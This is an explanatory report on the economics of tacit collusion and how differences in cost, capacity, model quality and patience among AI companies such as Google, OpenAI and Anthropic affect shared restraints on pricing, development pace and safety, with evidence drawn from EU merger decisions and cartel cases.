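# Different missions and business models as obstacles to coordination among AI companies

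## Tacit collusion and what AI companies could hold back

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms, without any explicit agreement, hold back from competing because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder. Economists developed the idea to explain high prices in industries with few sellers, and competition authorities use it when deciding whether to allow a merger. It also applies to the handful of companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These companies compete on price, speed and what they give away, and at times they would all earn more, or run less risk, if they all competed less.

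Economists generally find that firms hold back together more easily when they are similar. The leading AI companies earn money differently, answer to different owners and governments, and have leaders who disagree about what AI is for. They may therefore find it hard to settle on a shared restraint, keep to it and enforce it. This difficulty benefits the public when the restraint would be keeping prices high, but harms it when the restraint would be slowing down to give safety work time to catch up.

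### How tacit collusion works

If two petrol stations face each other across a remote crossroads, each owner can see the other's prices. An owner who cuts the price wins most of the passing cars until the other owner cuts too, and then both earn less than before. Both may work this out and keep their prices high without ever speaking to each other.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, sets out what tacit collusion requires. The firms must deal with each other repeatedly, because otherwise they have no later punishment to fear. The punishment must cost a firm more than it gained by deviating, which means breaking the restraint to gain at the others' expense. The other firms must also find it in their interest to punish a deviation once it has happened, or the threat won't be credible. The mildest punishment is a return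 to ordinary competition. Harsher ones include a temporary price war or an attack on the deviating firm alone. In one European case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a single rival's ships.

In the simplest version of the model, two firms sell the same product at the same unit cost. If they compete on price, each undercuts the other until price equals cost and neither makes a profit. If both instead keep the price high, they earn a combined profit of π in each period, and each takes half.

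The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to profit one period later compared with profit now. A euro next period is worth δ euros today, a euro in the period after that is worth δ², and so on. A firm that expects the high price to last for ever therefore values its profits at

π/2 + δπ/2 + δ²π/2 + … = (π/2) / (1 − δ).

A firm that deviates charges slightly less than its rival and takes the whole market for one period, which earns it π. Then the price war begins and it earns nothing more. Keeping to the high price is at least as good as deviating when

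(π/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

Economists call this lowest workable value the critical discount factor, and a higher one makes collusion harder. With n firms, each takes 1/n of the profit, while a firm that deviates still captures all of it. The condition becomes (π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.50, three need 0.67, four need 0.75 and five need 0.80. The size of the market makes no difference because π cancels.

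These thresholds look easy to meet. If a firm discounts the future only because of interest, 0.50 corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per period and 0.67 to a rate of 50%, and few large companies pay anything like that over the weeks or months in which a rival could respond. If nothing else mattered, collusion should be nearly everywhere, so the obstacles must lie in what the simple case leaves out. Ivaldi and colleagues add several of them one at a time. If two firms meet only every T periods, the threshold rises to (1/2) to the power 1/T, which is 0.84 when T is four. If in each period there is a probability μ that a newcomer enters and sells at cost, the threshold becomes 1/(2 − μ), or 0.67 when μ is 0.5. By contrast, when demand grows at a rate g per period, the threshold falls to 1/(2(1 + g)), because future profits are larger relative to what a firm could gain by deviating today,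 though a growing market also tends to attract newcomers who undo the effect. AI has both fast growth and frequent newcomers. Its companies also differ greatly, which makes the condition harder to meet for whichever of them has most to gain from deviating.

### How it differs from a cartel

Most countries forbid cartels, in which firms have agreed to act together, but the law is much more lenient where there is no agreement. The US Supreme Court, in a 1993 judgment quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Eva Cole Speaks at GCR Live Cartels 2022* (2022), described how firms in a concentrated market can reach a monopoly price just by recognising their shared interests, and called this "not in itself unlawful". An illegal agreement does not have to be in words. According to Panner (2018), a wink and a nod is enough if the parties really have agreed. The FTC's *Mini Roundtable on Oligopoly* (1999), a paper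 from the US competition authorities, notes that cartels face a trade-off, because members need to see clearly what the others are doing while keeping it hidden from the authorities.

Authorities can seldom punish tacit collusion, so they mostly try to prevent it. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007) observe in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a book chapter that grew out of the 2003 report, that policymakers have used the concept almost exclusively to judge mergers. Much of the best guidance on what makes restraint easy or hard therefore comes from merger guidelines.

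### Three tasks for any restraint

Companies that want to hold back together have to agree on a term, resist the temptation to deviate from it, and detect and punish deviations by others. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), a draft of new EU merger guidelines, sets out much the same requirements and adds that outsiders must not be able to disrupt the arrangement. These requirements are worth considering separately because a group of companies can meet one and fail at another.

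**Agreeing on a term.** The calculation above shows that a high price can last, but not that firms will arrive at one. Selling at cost forever is also stable in the same model, as is any price in between, and Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economists cannot predict which of these an industry will settle on. Firms that are not allowed to talk to each other need some other way to converge on a price.

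The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can often coordinate without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City on a given day, with no place or hour arranged and no way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth was no better a meeting place than many others, but people chose it because they expected the other person to expect them to. Schelling called this kind of solution a focal point, meaning one that people settle on without talking because it stands out to all of them.

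Schelling then tried cases in which the players wanted different things. In one, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to pay $25 in tax between them, and each wrote down a share separately. If the shares fell short of $25, each had to pay the full amount. Of the 16 people who answered, 12 split the bill in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling gave other players more facts, such as family size and spending habits, most of them went back to an even split. The extra facts suggested other ways to divide the bill, but none stood out, so people fell back on the crudest rule. AI companies that compare users, chips, revenue and safety records are in a similar position, and although they may still settle on a common term, it is likely to be crude.

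Schelling called his own sample unscientific, and later tests have been less encouraging. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes an experiment in which pairs of players had 90 seconds to divide discs worth real money on a screen. If both still claimed the same disc at the end, neither got anything. The discs' positions had no bearing on the rules, but in one lopsided layout, placing more valuable discs near one player raised that player's earnings about 10% above the other's over 72 matches. In many other matches, both players claimed the best disc and waited for the other to give way. Focal points seem to have less influence when the parties can signal to each other and both badly want the same thing.

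The critical discount factor measures how patient a firm must be to resist the temptation to deviate. The same condition applies to restraints that don't involve prices. If a firm gains G once by deviating and loses L in every later period, the restraint holds when δL/(1 − δ) ≥ G. In the two-firm case, G and L both equal π/2, so the critical discount factor is again 1/2. Large, infrequent prizes make restraint harder to sustain because they increase G and delay the punishment. The US government deliberately used this effect when it bought vaccines in bulk, which made each contract worth more to a supplier that deviated and put the next contract a long way off.

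A firm whose sales collapse may not know whether a rival has cheated or customers have simply stopped buying. If it never punishes, rivals can cheat and blame weak demand, so it sometimes has to start a price war even when nobody has cheated. Ivaldi and colleagues model a case where demand vanishes with probability μ in any period. The patience threshold for two firms rises to 1/(2(1 − μ)), which is 0.63 when μ is 0.2. When μ is above 0.5, no amount of patience is enough to sustain collusion.

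The International Competition Network's *ICN Recommended Practices for Merger Analysis* (2025) reports that some competition agencies do not ask whether firms can perform this third task, detecting and deterring deviations, because they believe tacit coordination can arise without it. For instance, firms that copy a market leader need to know very little about one another.

Either the first or the third task can also be easy while the other is hard. Ivaldi and colleagues note that firms selling standard products can easily work out the monopoly price, even if they cannot see how much each rival sells. When products differ, firms may see everything and still not know what counts as a breach. Ivaldi and colleagues ask, for example, whether a Christmas promotion breaches a tacit understanding on prices. AI companies face the same doubt when a rival offers a larger free allowance, or a faster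 model at an unchanged price.

### What AI companies could restrain

Competition authorities apply the term collusion to more than prices. The European Commission's draft also covers limits on new capacity and product features, delays to innovation and cuts in investment, and the International Competition Network has a similar list. AI companies could collude by holding back in five main areas, one of which is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

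| Restraint | What a deviation would be | When rivals would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping prices up | A price cut or a bigger free allowance | Within hours for posted prices, perhaps never for private contracts |
| Slowing the pace of development | A larger or faster training programme | Often only when the model comes out |
| Withholding open-weight models | Publishing a strong model | At once, but nobody can take it back |
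| Avoiding safety shortcuts | Skipping or shortening tests | Perhaps only after a leak or an accident |
| Offering little to people whose work is no longer needed | Free services, cash or a share of profits | At once, though different offers are hard to compare |

Economists and regulators disagree most about the pace of development. Ivaldi and colleagues judged collusion on research and development "very unlikely" because rivals cannot observe each other's research, results are uncertain, and years may pass between a decision and its effect. The two newer documents treat delayed launches and reduced investment as real possibilities even in growing, innovative markets. However, they are lists of things for officials to look out for, and neither measures how often such delay occurs. The older objection still applies to work inside an AI company, but less to releases, which are public and now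 come every few months.

Limiting computing capacity is a possible middle course, since a data centre is much easier to see than an algorithm. But when a company builds early, its rivals cannot reverse it. Ivaldi and colleagues cite an analysis of the paper industry which found no scope for collusion on capacity when demand was constant and the plant never wore out. They add that collusion becomes possible again when demand grows quickly or equipment loses its value quickly, because firms then have to keep building and can respond to each other. AI chips fit this second case better than paper mills do.

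The same mechanics can support restraint that the public would want, because the inequality doesn't depend on whether customers gain or lose. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, would hold if each company expected that speeding up would make the others race, and feared that race more than it valued a short lead. Schelling was interested in this kind of restraint, and wanted to know how enemies who cannot or will not negotiate still keep a war limited. The economist Robert Sugden, in an interview with the American Economic Association, suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union may have tacitly conceded each other's spheres of influence, in Hungary in 1956 and in the Cuban missile crisis.

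An agreement to slow AI development has a difficulty that ordinary price collusion lacks. If one breakthrough could drive the other companies out of the market, they could no longer punish the company that made it, so the threat of punishment would not deter anyone. Ivaldi and colleagues give this as a reason why price collusion is fragile in innovative industries, and the problem is worse when the breakthrough itself is what the firms are trying to hold back. The 2026 proposals for a joint slowdown have to overcome this difficulty.

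### Why it matters what companies offer people without work

The last restraint in the table is the least familiar. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending, mostly by wage earners, makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would largely disappear, along with much of that spending. Strikes would no longer be effective, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

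Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in the essay series The Intelligence Curse, comparing such a future to countries that depend on oil income. Rulers with oil income gain little from educating or employing their people, so they tend to neglect them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that a model processes), relies on the same comparison but overstates it. It counts Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, although both are rich by world standards and spend heavily on their citizens. Income that does not depend on labour weakens the incentive to look after people, but it does not determine how they will fare.

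These works bear directly on collusion, though none is mainly about it. If a few companies come to control most productive AI, people who have no labour to withhold will still have votes, savings and attention. The companies will want these because they want users for their products, permission to build data centres and the goodwill of governments. As long as the companies are rivals, any of them can gain by offering more than the others, such as free access, cheap services or a share of the profits. If they all hold back, that reason for generosity disappears. They could do this without meeting, as long as each offered no more than the rest.

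Rivalry between AI companies gives people only limited protection. The companies have little reason to compete for someone who has no money and lives in a country whose government they can ignore. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to push firms into reducing human oversight of AI, because firms that keep it will be slower. More competition may therefore bring the public better offers but reduce human control over the technology.

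### The companies

**Google** develops the Gemini models and pays for them mainly with advertising on its search engine and YouTube, along with its growing cloud computing business, which rents out computing power. It also owns part of Anthropic.

**Meta**, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all its revenue from advertising and uses its models largely to improve those services.

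**Microsoft** sells software subscriptions and cloud computing. It owns a large stake in OpenAI and also trains models of its own.

**OpenAI**, which makes ChatGPT, gets most of its revenue from subscriptions and sales to businesses, but it spends more than it earns and relies on investors to cover the difference.

**Anthropic** makes the Claude models and earns most of its money from businesses and software developers. It too has needed large sums from investors to pay for computing.

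**SpaceXAI** makes the Grok models. It belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, so rocket launches, satellite internet subscriptions and SpaceX's investors stand behind it.

**Nvidia** designs the chips that most of the others depend on. It makes its money by selling them, so it profits from the race no matter who is ahead.

The main Chinese developers are funded in different ways. Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on revenue from online shopping and advertising, DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Moonshot AI and Z.ai have relied on outside investors. Many of their strongest models are open-weight.

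## How unequal costs, capacity and patience weaken a tacit agreement

The calculations so far assume identical firms. When firms differ, each has its own critical discount factor, and a restraint lasts only if every firm is patient enough to reach its own threshold. The earlier condition δL/(1 − δ) ≥ G, which compares a single gain G with a repeated loss L, rearranges to δ ≥ G/(G + L). A firm with an advantage over its rivals tends to have a smaller L, because it would still do fairly well if everyone competed, and sometimes it also has a larger G.

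Economists have worked out how differences in cost, capacity, quality and patience affect a tacit agreement. AI companies have a rough counterpart to each: the cost of answering a query, the computing power a company controls, the quality of its models, and the cash it holds or can raise. This is only an analogy, because the formulas describe firms that sell one kind of product and compete on its price. They show the direction of each difference's effect, but the numbers are not estimates for the AI industry.

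### Unequal costs

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which one makes at a low unit cost, cL, and the other at a higher unit cost, cH. Customers buy a total quantity D as long as the price is no higher than r, the most they will pay. Ivaldi and colleagues chose this kind of demand so that both firms would want to charge the same price, r, despite their different costs. They could then focus on whether each firm would keep to that price if the two shared the customers equally.

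The high-cost firm is in the same position as before. If it undercuts, it doubles its profit for one period and then earns nothing, because its rival can always undersell it. It therefore needs a discount factor of 1/2. The low-cost firm has less to fear. In a price war it can charge just under cH, take every customer and still earn (cH − cL)D per period. It keeps to the high price only when

(r − cL)D / (2(1 − δ)) ≥ (r − cL)D + δ(cH − cL)D / (1 − δ).

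The left side is the value of sharing the market for ever. The right side adds one period of serving the whole market at the high price to the profits of the price war that follows. Dividing by (r − cL)D and rearranging gives

δ ≥ 1/(2 − γ), where γ = 2(cH − cL)/(r − cL).

The symbol γ measures the cost advantage. It is 0 when costs are equal and reaches 1 when the low-cost firm would earn as much in a price war as by sharing.

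With r = 10, cL = 2 and cH = 4, γ is 0.5 and the critical discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.67. For each unit of demand, the low-cost firm earns 4 per period by holding back. If it deviates, it earns 8 once and 2 per period afterward, so its one-time gain G is 4 and its per-period loss L is 2. This cost gap raises the critical discount factor as much as adding a third identical firm would. If cH were 6, the low-cost firm would earn 4 per period even in a price war, and no amount of patience would keep it in the arrangement.

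The firms can reduce the damage by letting the low-cost firm serve more of the customers. Call its share α. The high-cost firm, left with 1 − α, will stay only if δ ≥ α, so the most it can give up is a share that leaves α equal to δ. Putting that share into the low-cost firm's condition gives

δ ≥ 1/(2 − γ/2).

In the example, the threshold is 0.57, with the low-cost firm serving 57% of the market. The threshold stays above 0.50 because each customer given to one firm makes the other more tempted to deviate.

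Firms that can't talk to each other would also have to arrive at the 57% separately. An even split stands out far more, as it did to most of Schelling's players when they had many facts to weigh. Ivaldi and colleagues add that when firms' costs differ, an industry may have no focal point for its prices. With more ordinary demand, the firms would not even want the same price. For example, if customers buy 10 − p units at a price of p, a monopolist with a unit cost of 2 would charge 6, while one with a unit cost of 4 would charge 7.

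Uneven market shares are a poor guide to how fragile a restraint is. If two firms had identical costs but one served only a fraction s of the customers, that firm would need a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep to the agreement, or 0.80 for a share of 20%. But Ivaldi and colleagues point out that identical firms have no obvious reason to divide a market unevenly. Unequal shares usually reflect some underlying difference between the firms, and they may be what holds the agreement together. Comparing AI companies' user numbers is therefore of little use unless we know why they differ.

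Having fewer firms can also make collusion easier by more than unequal costs make it harder. Ivaldi and colleagues consider three equal firms, two of which merge and lower their costs. The merger changes the threshold from 0.67 to 1/(2 − γ/2), which is lower if γ is below 1. In this model, a merger between two AI companies would usually make collusion easier even if it created a clear cost leader.

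In the analogy, unit cost corresponds to the cost of answering a query. A company that answers queries more cheaply than its rivals could better survive a price war, and would also spend less if it broke a tacit agreement to limit free access. The analogy is loose because the formula leaves out fixed costs, and much of the cost of AI comes from training models, which costs the same however many people use them.

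### Unequal capacity

A firm with limited capacity gains less by undercutting, since it can't serve all the customers it attracts. Limits on its rivals' capacity also make it harder for them to punish it. When all firms have the same capacity, these effects work in opposite directions. When capacities differ, the largest firm gains the most from undercutting and faces the weakest punishment.

In a simple example, two firms produce at no cost and 100 customers each want one unit. The large firm can serve 80 customers and the small one 40. If they share the market in proportion to capacity, the large firm serves about 67 customers at the full price. By undercutting slightly, it could serve 80. However low the small firm then cuts its price, it can serve only 40 customers, so the large firm can still charge the other 60 the full price. The large firm therefore gains the equivalent of about 13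 customers when it deviates and loses about 7 in each later period, which gives a critical discount factor of 0.67. If each firm could serve 60 customers, the critical discount factor would be 0.50.

The general formula for two firms is

δ ≥ 1/(1 + λ),

where λ is the small firm's capacity divided by the large firm's. The threshold is 0.67 when λ is one half and 0.80 when λ is one quarter.

This result comes from *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003), which extends it to any number of firms. The threshold is then the largest firm's share of total capacity, provided that the others together cannot serve the whole market. Scarce capacity can lower the threshold considerably. Four equal firms that can each serve 30 of the 100 customers need a discount factor of only 0.25, because none could take on many more customers by cutting its price. If each could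 serve the whole market alone, they would need 0.75.

The pattern changes when the smaller firms can jointly replace the largest. Only total capacity then matters, and the threshold discount factor is 1 − M/K, where M is the number of customers and K is the sum of the firms' capacities, counting each firm's capacity only up to M. Unequal capacities can even make the agreement easier to sustain. In a market of 100 customers, three firms that can each serve 100 need a discount factor of at least 0.67. If one could serve 200 and the others 50 each, K would fall from 300 to 200 and the threshold to 0.50. Neither small firm could take the whole market for itself any longer, but together they could still serve everyone if the largest firm deviated.

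For AI companies, computing power is the nearest thing to capacity. If the rest of the industry doesn't have enough spare computing power to take on the leader's users, the leader can break a restraint on prices and keep many of those users. Similarly, a company with far more chips than its rivals loses less if a slowdown in development collapses, because it expects to do well in a race.

The comparison is also limited because Compte and colleagues take capacity as fixed, whereas AI companies keep adding to theirs. Google and Microsoft also rent out computing power, so the capacity a company could use in a price war depends on its contracts as well as on what it owns.

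### Better products

A better product has much the same effect as a lower cost. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms with the same unit cost, c. Customers will pay r for one firm's product and r + b for the other's, where b is the value they place on the extra quality. To share the market, the firms must keep their prices exactly b apart. In a price war, the firm with the better product can charge just under c + b and win every customer.

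This is mathematically the same as a market in which both products are equally good but the firm that had the better product here has a cost of c − b. The cost formula therefore applies, with γ = 2b/(r − c + b). If r is 10, c is 4 and b is 2, γ is again 0.5 and the threshold 0.67. If users valued an AI company's model at 2 more per query, the company would have the same temptation as one whose cost per query was 2 lower.

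A lower-quality firm is sometimes the one most likely to break a tacit agreement. *Cartel Stability under Quality Differentiation* (Bos and Marini, 2018) assumes that firms keep the market shares they had before colluding. The firm with the smallest margin under ordinary competition then has the strongest incentive to deviate, and when costs are close enough, this is the firm with the lowest quality. So a company with a weaker AI model may be the first to break a restraint if the agreement holds it to its small market share, while the leader may be the first if the agreement treats all companies equally.

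Products can also differ without one being better. One model may suit programmers while another suits people who want help with their writing. A price cut then attracts fewer of the rival's customers. This lowers the temptation to deviate, but it also makes a price war less damaging. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that the overall effect is ambiguous. A quality lead in AI may also be brief, whereas the formula assumes that b never changes.

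### Unequal patience

Economists call a firm a maverick if its costs, aims or patience differ so much that it will not join a restraint the others would accept. Ivaldi and colleagues give an example with three firms that have equal costs but differ in patience. The two patient firms share a discount factor δ above 2/3, the minimum that three equal firms need to sustain a tacit agreement. The third has a lower discount factor, δ′, and would deviate if each firm had a third of the market.

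The patient firms could try to keep it in by accepting smaller shares. A firm with share α earns α/(1 − δ) times the market's profit per period by holding back, against 1 by deviating, so each patient firm needs a share of at least 1 − δ. That leaves at most 1 − 2(1 − δ), or 2δ − 1, for the maverick, which stays only if (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ′) ≥ 1. Collusion therefore fails when

δ′ < 2(1 − δ).

If the two patient firms have a discount factor (δ) of 0.75, each needs 25% of the market to keep to the agreement, which leaves up to 50% for the maverick. With that share, the maverick will stay if its own discount factor is at least 0.50, compared with 0.67 under equal shares. If δ is 0.90, the patient firms need only 10% each, and the remaining 80% is enough to keep a maverick whose discount factor is as low as 0.20.

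The same reasoning applies to any number of firms. According to *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* (Obara and Zincenko, 2017), n firms with equal costs can collude if and only if their average discount factor is at least (n − 1)/n. In the example above, the discount factors 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50 average exactly 2/3, the minimum for three firms. Differences in patience therefore don't prevent collusion as long as the average is high enough.

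However, the firms in Obara and Zincenko's model can divide the market flexibly by communicating, which firms in a tacit arrangement can't do. The patient companies would each have to work out that the least patient one should get half the market, and then give up that share without being asked. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, describes an arrangement in which the impatient firms start with the largest share and gradually cede it to the patient ones. This suits the firms' different levels of patience, but it would be even harder to reach without communication.

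Cash reserves are a natural but imperfect measure of a company's patience. Obara and Zincenko note that a firm facing a higher interest rate puts more weight on current profits. A company that must soon raise more money may feel the same pressure, while one with a profitable older business can wait. But a company with plenty of cash may still be impatient if its managers' pay depends on the current share price or its investors want quick results, and a loss-making company may be patient if its investors are.

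A company's beliefs about the technology also affect its patience. Suppose that in each period an outsider has a probability ρ of making a breakthrough that drives the existing firms out of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues show that this risk has the same effect as reducing the discount factor from δ to (1 − ρ)δ. A company with a discount factor of 0.90 that puts the risk at 20% per period will behave as if its discount factor were 0.72. A rival with the same discount factor that puts the risk at 2% will behave as if it were 0.88.

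Companies may also misjudge each other. Parilina and Tampieri (2022), in *Faking Patience with Tacit Collusion*, study two firms that do not know each other's discount factors. An impatient firm in that position might cooperate for a while to reassure its rival, then deviate when the gain is unusually large. Ivaldi and colleagues advise regulators to check whether a maverick firm's behaviour has a lasting or a temporary cause, and a shortage of cash could be either.

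### Seeing a deviation

Most of these formulas assume that firms notice a deviation at once. Differences between firms make it harder to tell a rival's price cut from a fall in demand.

If two companies sell nearly the same coding tool, a slump in demand hits both, so when only one loses customers, the other has most likely undercut it. If one sells coding tools and the other sells a general chatbot, their slumps come at different times, and they learn much less from comparing sales. Raith (1996) makes this argument formally in *Product differentiation, uncertainty and the stability of collusion*. As products become less alike, the random changes in demand for them become less correlated, so firms find it harder to tell those changes from small deviations by a rival.

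Differences in firm size weaken a tacit agreement even when the products are identical. *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms* (Garrod and Olczak, 2017) models firms that know their own prices and sales but not their rivals'. Demand varies randomly within a known range. Customers see every price and buy from the cheapest firm with spare capacity. When prices are equal, customers divide among the firms in proportion to capacity.

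Suppose demand in the earlier example, where the two firms can serve 80 and 40 customers, varies between 90 and 102. If both keep to the high price, the large firm serves between 60 and 68 customers. If the small firm secretly undercuts, it fills its 40 places and leaves between 50 and 62 for the large firm. When the large firm serves 61, it can't tell whether demand was low or its rival cheated. The small firm can always tell whether its rival cheated, because it serves between 30 and 34 customers when both keep to the high price and between 10 and 22 when the large firm undercuts. If both firms had a capacity of 60, each would serve between 45 and 51 customers when both kept to the high price and between 30 and 42 when the other undercut, so neither could cheat unnoticed.

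The large firm will therefore start some price wars when nobody has cheated. Garrod and Olczak show that this divides the critical discount factor by 1 − q, where q is the probability that sales look suspicious when nobody has cheated. In the example, q is 0.25 if every level of demand from 90 to 102 is equally likely. The difference in capacity raises the critical discount factor to 0.67, and poor detection raises it further to 0.89. For two equal firms it remains 0.50.

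The smallest firm's deviations are the hardest to detect because it takes the fewest customers from the others. If a small AI company quietly offered discounts to business customers, the larger companies might not notice the effect on their sales for some time.

When inequality between firms prevents collusion, prices do not necessarily fall. In the same example, by Garrod and Olczak's formula, the average price under ordinary competition is 75% of the maximum when the firms are equal and 87.5% when one has twice the other's capacity. The large firm can charge more because many customers cannot buy elsewhere. If demand varies enough, equal firms that collude but have frequent price wars can charge less on average than unequal firms that compete.

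### Harsher punishments and side payments

The argument that unequal costs weaken a tacit agreement depends on firms punishing cheating by returning to ordinary competition. Miklós-Thal (2008), in *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry*, shows that the argument is considerably weaker if firms can threaten a harsher punishment.

In the cost example, ordinary competition leaves the low-cost firm earning 2 per unit, because it can sell at just under its rival's cost of 4. But the high-cost firm could respond to a deviation by posting a price of 2, the low-cost firm's own cost. The low-cost firm would have to match that price and would earn nothing. The high-cost firm would not lose money as long as all the customers went to its rival. Under this threat, a low-cost firm that earns 4 per period by sharing would get 8 once by deviating and then nothing, so the critical discount factor falls back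 to 0.50. Miklós-Thal concludes that if equally efficient firms could sustain some collusion, unequal ones could too.

The threat is open to doubt because it requires the high-cost firm to offer to sell for 2 what costs it 4 to make. If the low-cost firm raised its price, the high-cost firm would have to serve every customer at a loss. Many economists rule out such behaviour as implausible. Miklós-Thal replies that in a larger group the firms could take turns posting the low price. Two firms could use the low price briefly and then go back to colluding, provided they were patient enough for the later high profits to make up for the risk.

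A side payment is a transfer, in money or in kind, that compensates one party for accepting a restraint. If firms can make such payments, a cost difference can help them coordinate. The low-cost firm serves the whole market, earns 8 per unit and pays its rival to stay out. The rival has higher costs and would earn only 6, once, by undercutting, so a modest payment keeps it out. With the harshest punishments, the threshold is 6/14, or 0.43. At that threshold, the high-cost firm receives about 3.4 per unit for making nothing, compared with 3 for supplying half the market, and the low-cost firm keeps about 4.6 instead of 4.

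If the firms can make side payments but cannot threaten anything worse than ordinary competition, the benefit of the payments and the weakness of the punishment cancel out in this example. The results for r = 10, cL = 2 and cH = 4 vary widely with what the firms are able to do:

| Arrangement | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| Equal costs, for comparison | 0.50 |
| Equal shares, ordinary competition as punishment | 0.67 |
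| Larger share for the low-cost firm, ordinary competition as punishment | 0.57 |
| Side payments, ordinary competition as punishment | 0.50 |
| Equal shares, harshest punishment | 0.50 |
| Side payments, harshest punishment | 0.43 |

Miklós-Thal's model places no limits on side payments, which is unrealistic because competition law generally forbids them. Without side payments, even the harshest punishments don't remove every difficulty. When demand falls as prices rise, a deal that the firms could not jointly improve on has a price above the one the low-cost firm would choose for itself. By deviating, that firm both wins customers and moves to its preferred price. The effect can be small, as in the earlier case where customers buy 10 − p units and the threshold for such a deal is only about 0.51.

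The standard view that unequal costs weaken a tacit agreement therefore depends less on the temptation to cheat than on two practical problems. The firms still have to find a common price and a division of the market, a question Miklós-Thal sets aside. The high-cost firm must also be able to threaten convincingly to sell below its own cost. An AI company with expensive models and large cash reserves could make that threat, because it could afford to answer many unprofitable queries if its rival let it take the customers. Rivals might not believe a company that depended on its next round of investment. By this analogy, large cash reserves make a company better able to punish others as well as more patient.

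Harsher threats do not help in the same way when capacities differ. Garrod and Olczak note that if customers divide in proportion to capacity, no punishment can lower the threshold below the largest firm's share of total capacity. Even if a small firm cuts its price to zero, it can serve only 40 of the 100 customers.

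## What other industries and experiments show

Firms that collude tacitly leave no minutes or emails, so researchers have relied on indirect evidence from merger decisions, convicted cartels and laboratory experiments. The evidence from merger decisions and cartels seems at first to conflict. European officials have worried about tacit collusion mainly where two similar firms lead a market, while the cartels they catch usually have more members, often of very different sizes.

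### Merger decisions

Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, searched more than 2,400 European Commission merger reports from 1990 to 2004 and found 62 in which the Commission had seriously considered whether the remaining firms would collude tacitly. The Commission intervened in 25 of these mergers, which covered 222 markets. It objected to likely tacit collusion in 29 of the markets and to a single dominant firm in 89, and raised no objection in the other 104.

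Most of these mergers affected several closely related markets, such as the same product in different countries. Such markets tend to share features like barriers to entry, so if the Commission objected in one and not in another, the most likely reason was the firms' sizes. Davies and Olczak could predict 79% of the decisions from two numbers, the combined share of the two largest firms and the ratio of the second firm's share to the first's. For example, suppose the largest firm would have 45% of the market after the merger. Their model predicts an objection to tacit collusion if the second firm is nearly as big, and an objection to dominance if it is much smaller. For sizes in between, it predicts no objection, because the second firm is big enough to constrain the leader but too different in size to collude with it.

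Davies, Olczak and Coles, who published the full merger study in 2011, found that the Commission had raised nearly all its objections about tacit collusion in markets with two fairly equal leaders. The study covers the same decisions, so it is not a second test.

The decisions also show only what officials believed. The Commission takes advice from economists and commissioned the 2003 report by Ivaldi and colleagues, so its decisions were bound to agree with the theory to some extent. It has since become more reluctant to cite tacit collusion. Davies and Olczak found 13 comparable mergers between May 2004 and mid-2007, covering 274 markets, and the Commission cited tacit collusion in only two of those markets.

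### Cartels

Davies and Olczak then looked at 41 cartels that the Commission had successfully prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. The average cartel had six members and the median had five. They also list earlier studies, several of them American, in which the median was between six and ten members.

Only five of the 41 cartels had two leading firms large and similar enough to have made the Commission worry about tacit collusion in a merger. Another 11 had one dominant member, typically with about half of the cartel's sales, while the next largest often had 20% or less. In the remaining 25, no firm was large enough for the merger model to predict an objection of either kind.

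Davies and Olczak quote the best-known review of cartel studies, by Levenstein and Suslow (2006), on "the lack of a clear empirical relationship" between cartels and the number of firms in a market. They add that researchers had paid much less systematic attention to differences among cartel members. One exception is a study of 24 European cases by Grout and Sonderegger, who found considerable differences in market share, for instance in the cartels for citric acid and for methionine, an animal feed additive.

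Cartel members that differ from one another can reach an agreement and still have trouble keeping to it. *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric* (Mason, 2018) gives the example of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. In 1982 Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, had a quota of 7.65 million barrels a day and pumped 6.96 million. Iran pumped 2.40 million barrels against a quota of 1.20 million, and Venezuela 1.95 million against 1.50 million. OPEC responded by cutting the Saudi quota to 5 million barrels for 1983 and raising the other two. Saudi Arabia kept to its quota again, while Venezuela exceeded its new one by about 11% and Iran by about 2%. The large oil companies in Texas had a similar problem with small producers in the 1930s. They asked the government for help, and the state regulator set quotas that favoured the small producers.

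### Why unlike firms form cartels

*Explicit vs Tacit Collusion* (Garrod and Olczak, 2017) points out that researchers have found many dissimilar members in legal cartels, which had nothing to hide, much as they have in convicted ones. This suggests that the pattern among convicted cartels is not just a result of authorities failing to catch pairs of similar firms, which may find it easier to keep a secret.

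They develop a different explanation, which others had suggested as early as the 1970s. Firms that can collude tacitly have little reason to risk prosecution, so cartels appear mainly where tacit collusion works badly. As in their work on detecting deviations, firms in the model see only their own sales and sometimes start a price war by mistake. Cartel members avoid these mistakes by secretly showing each other their sales figures, but they risk a fine.

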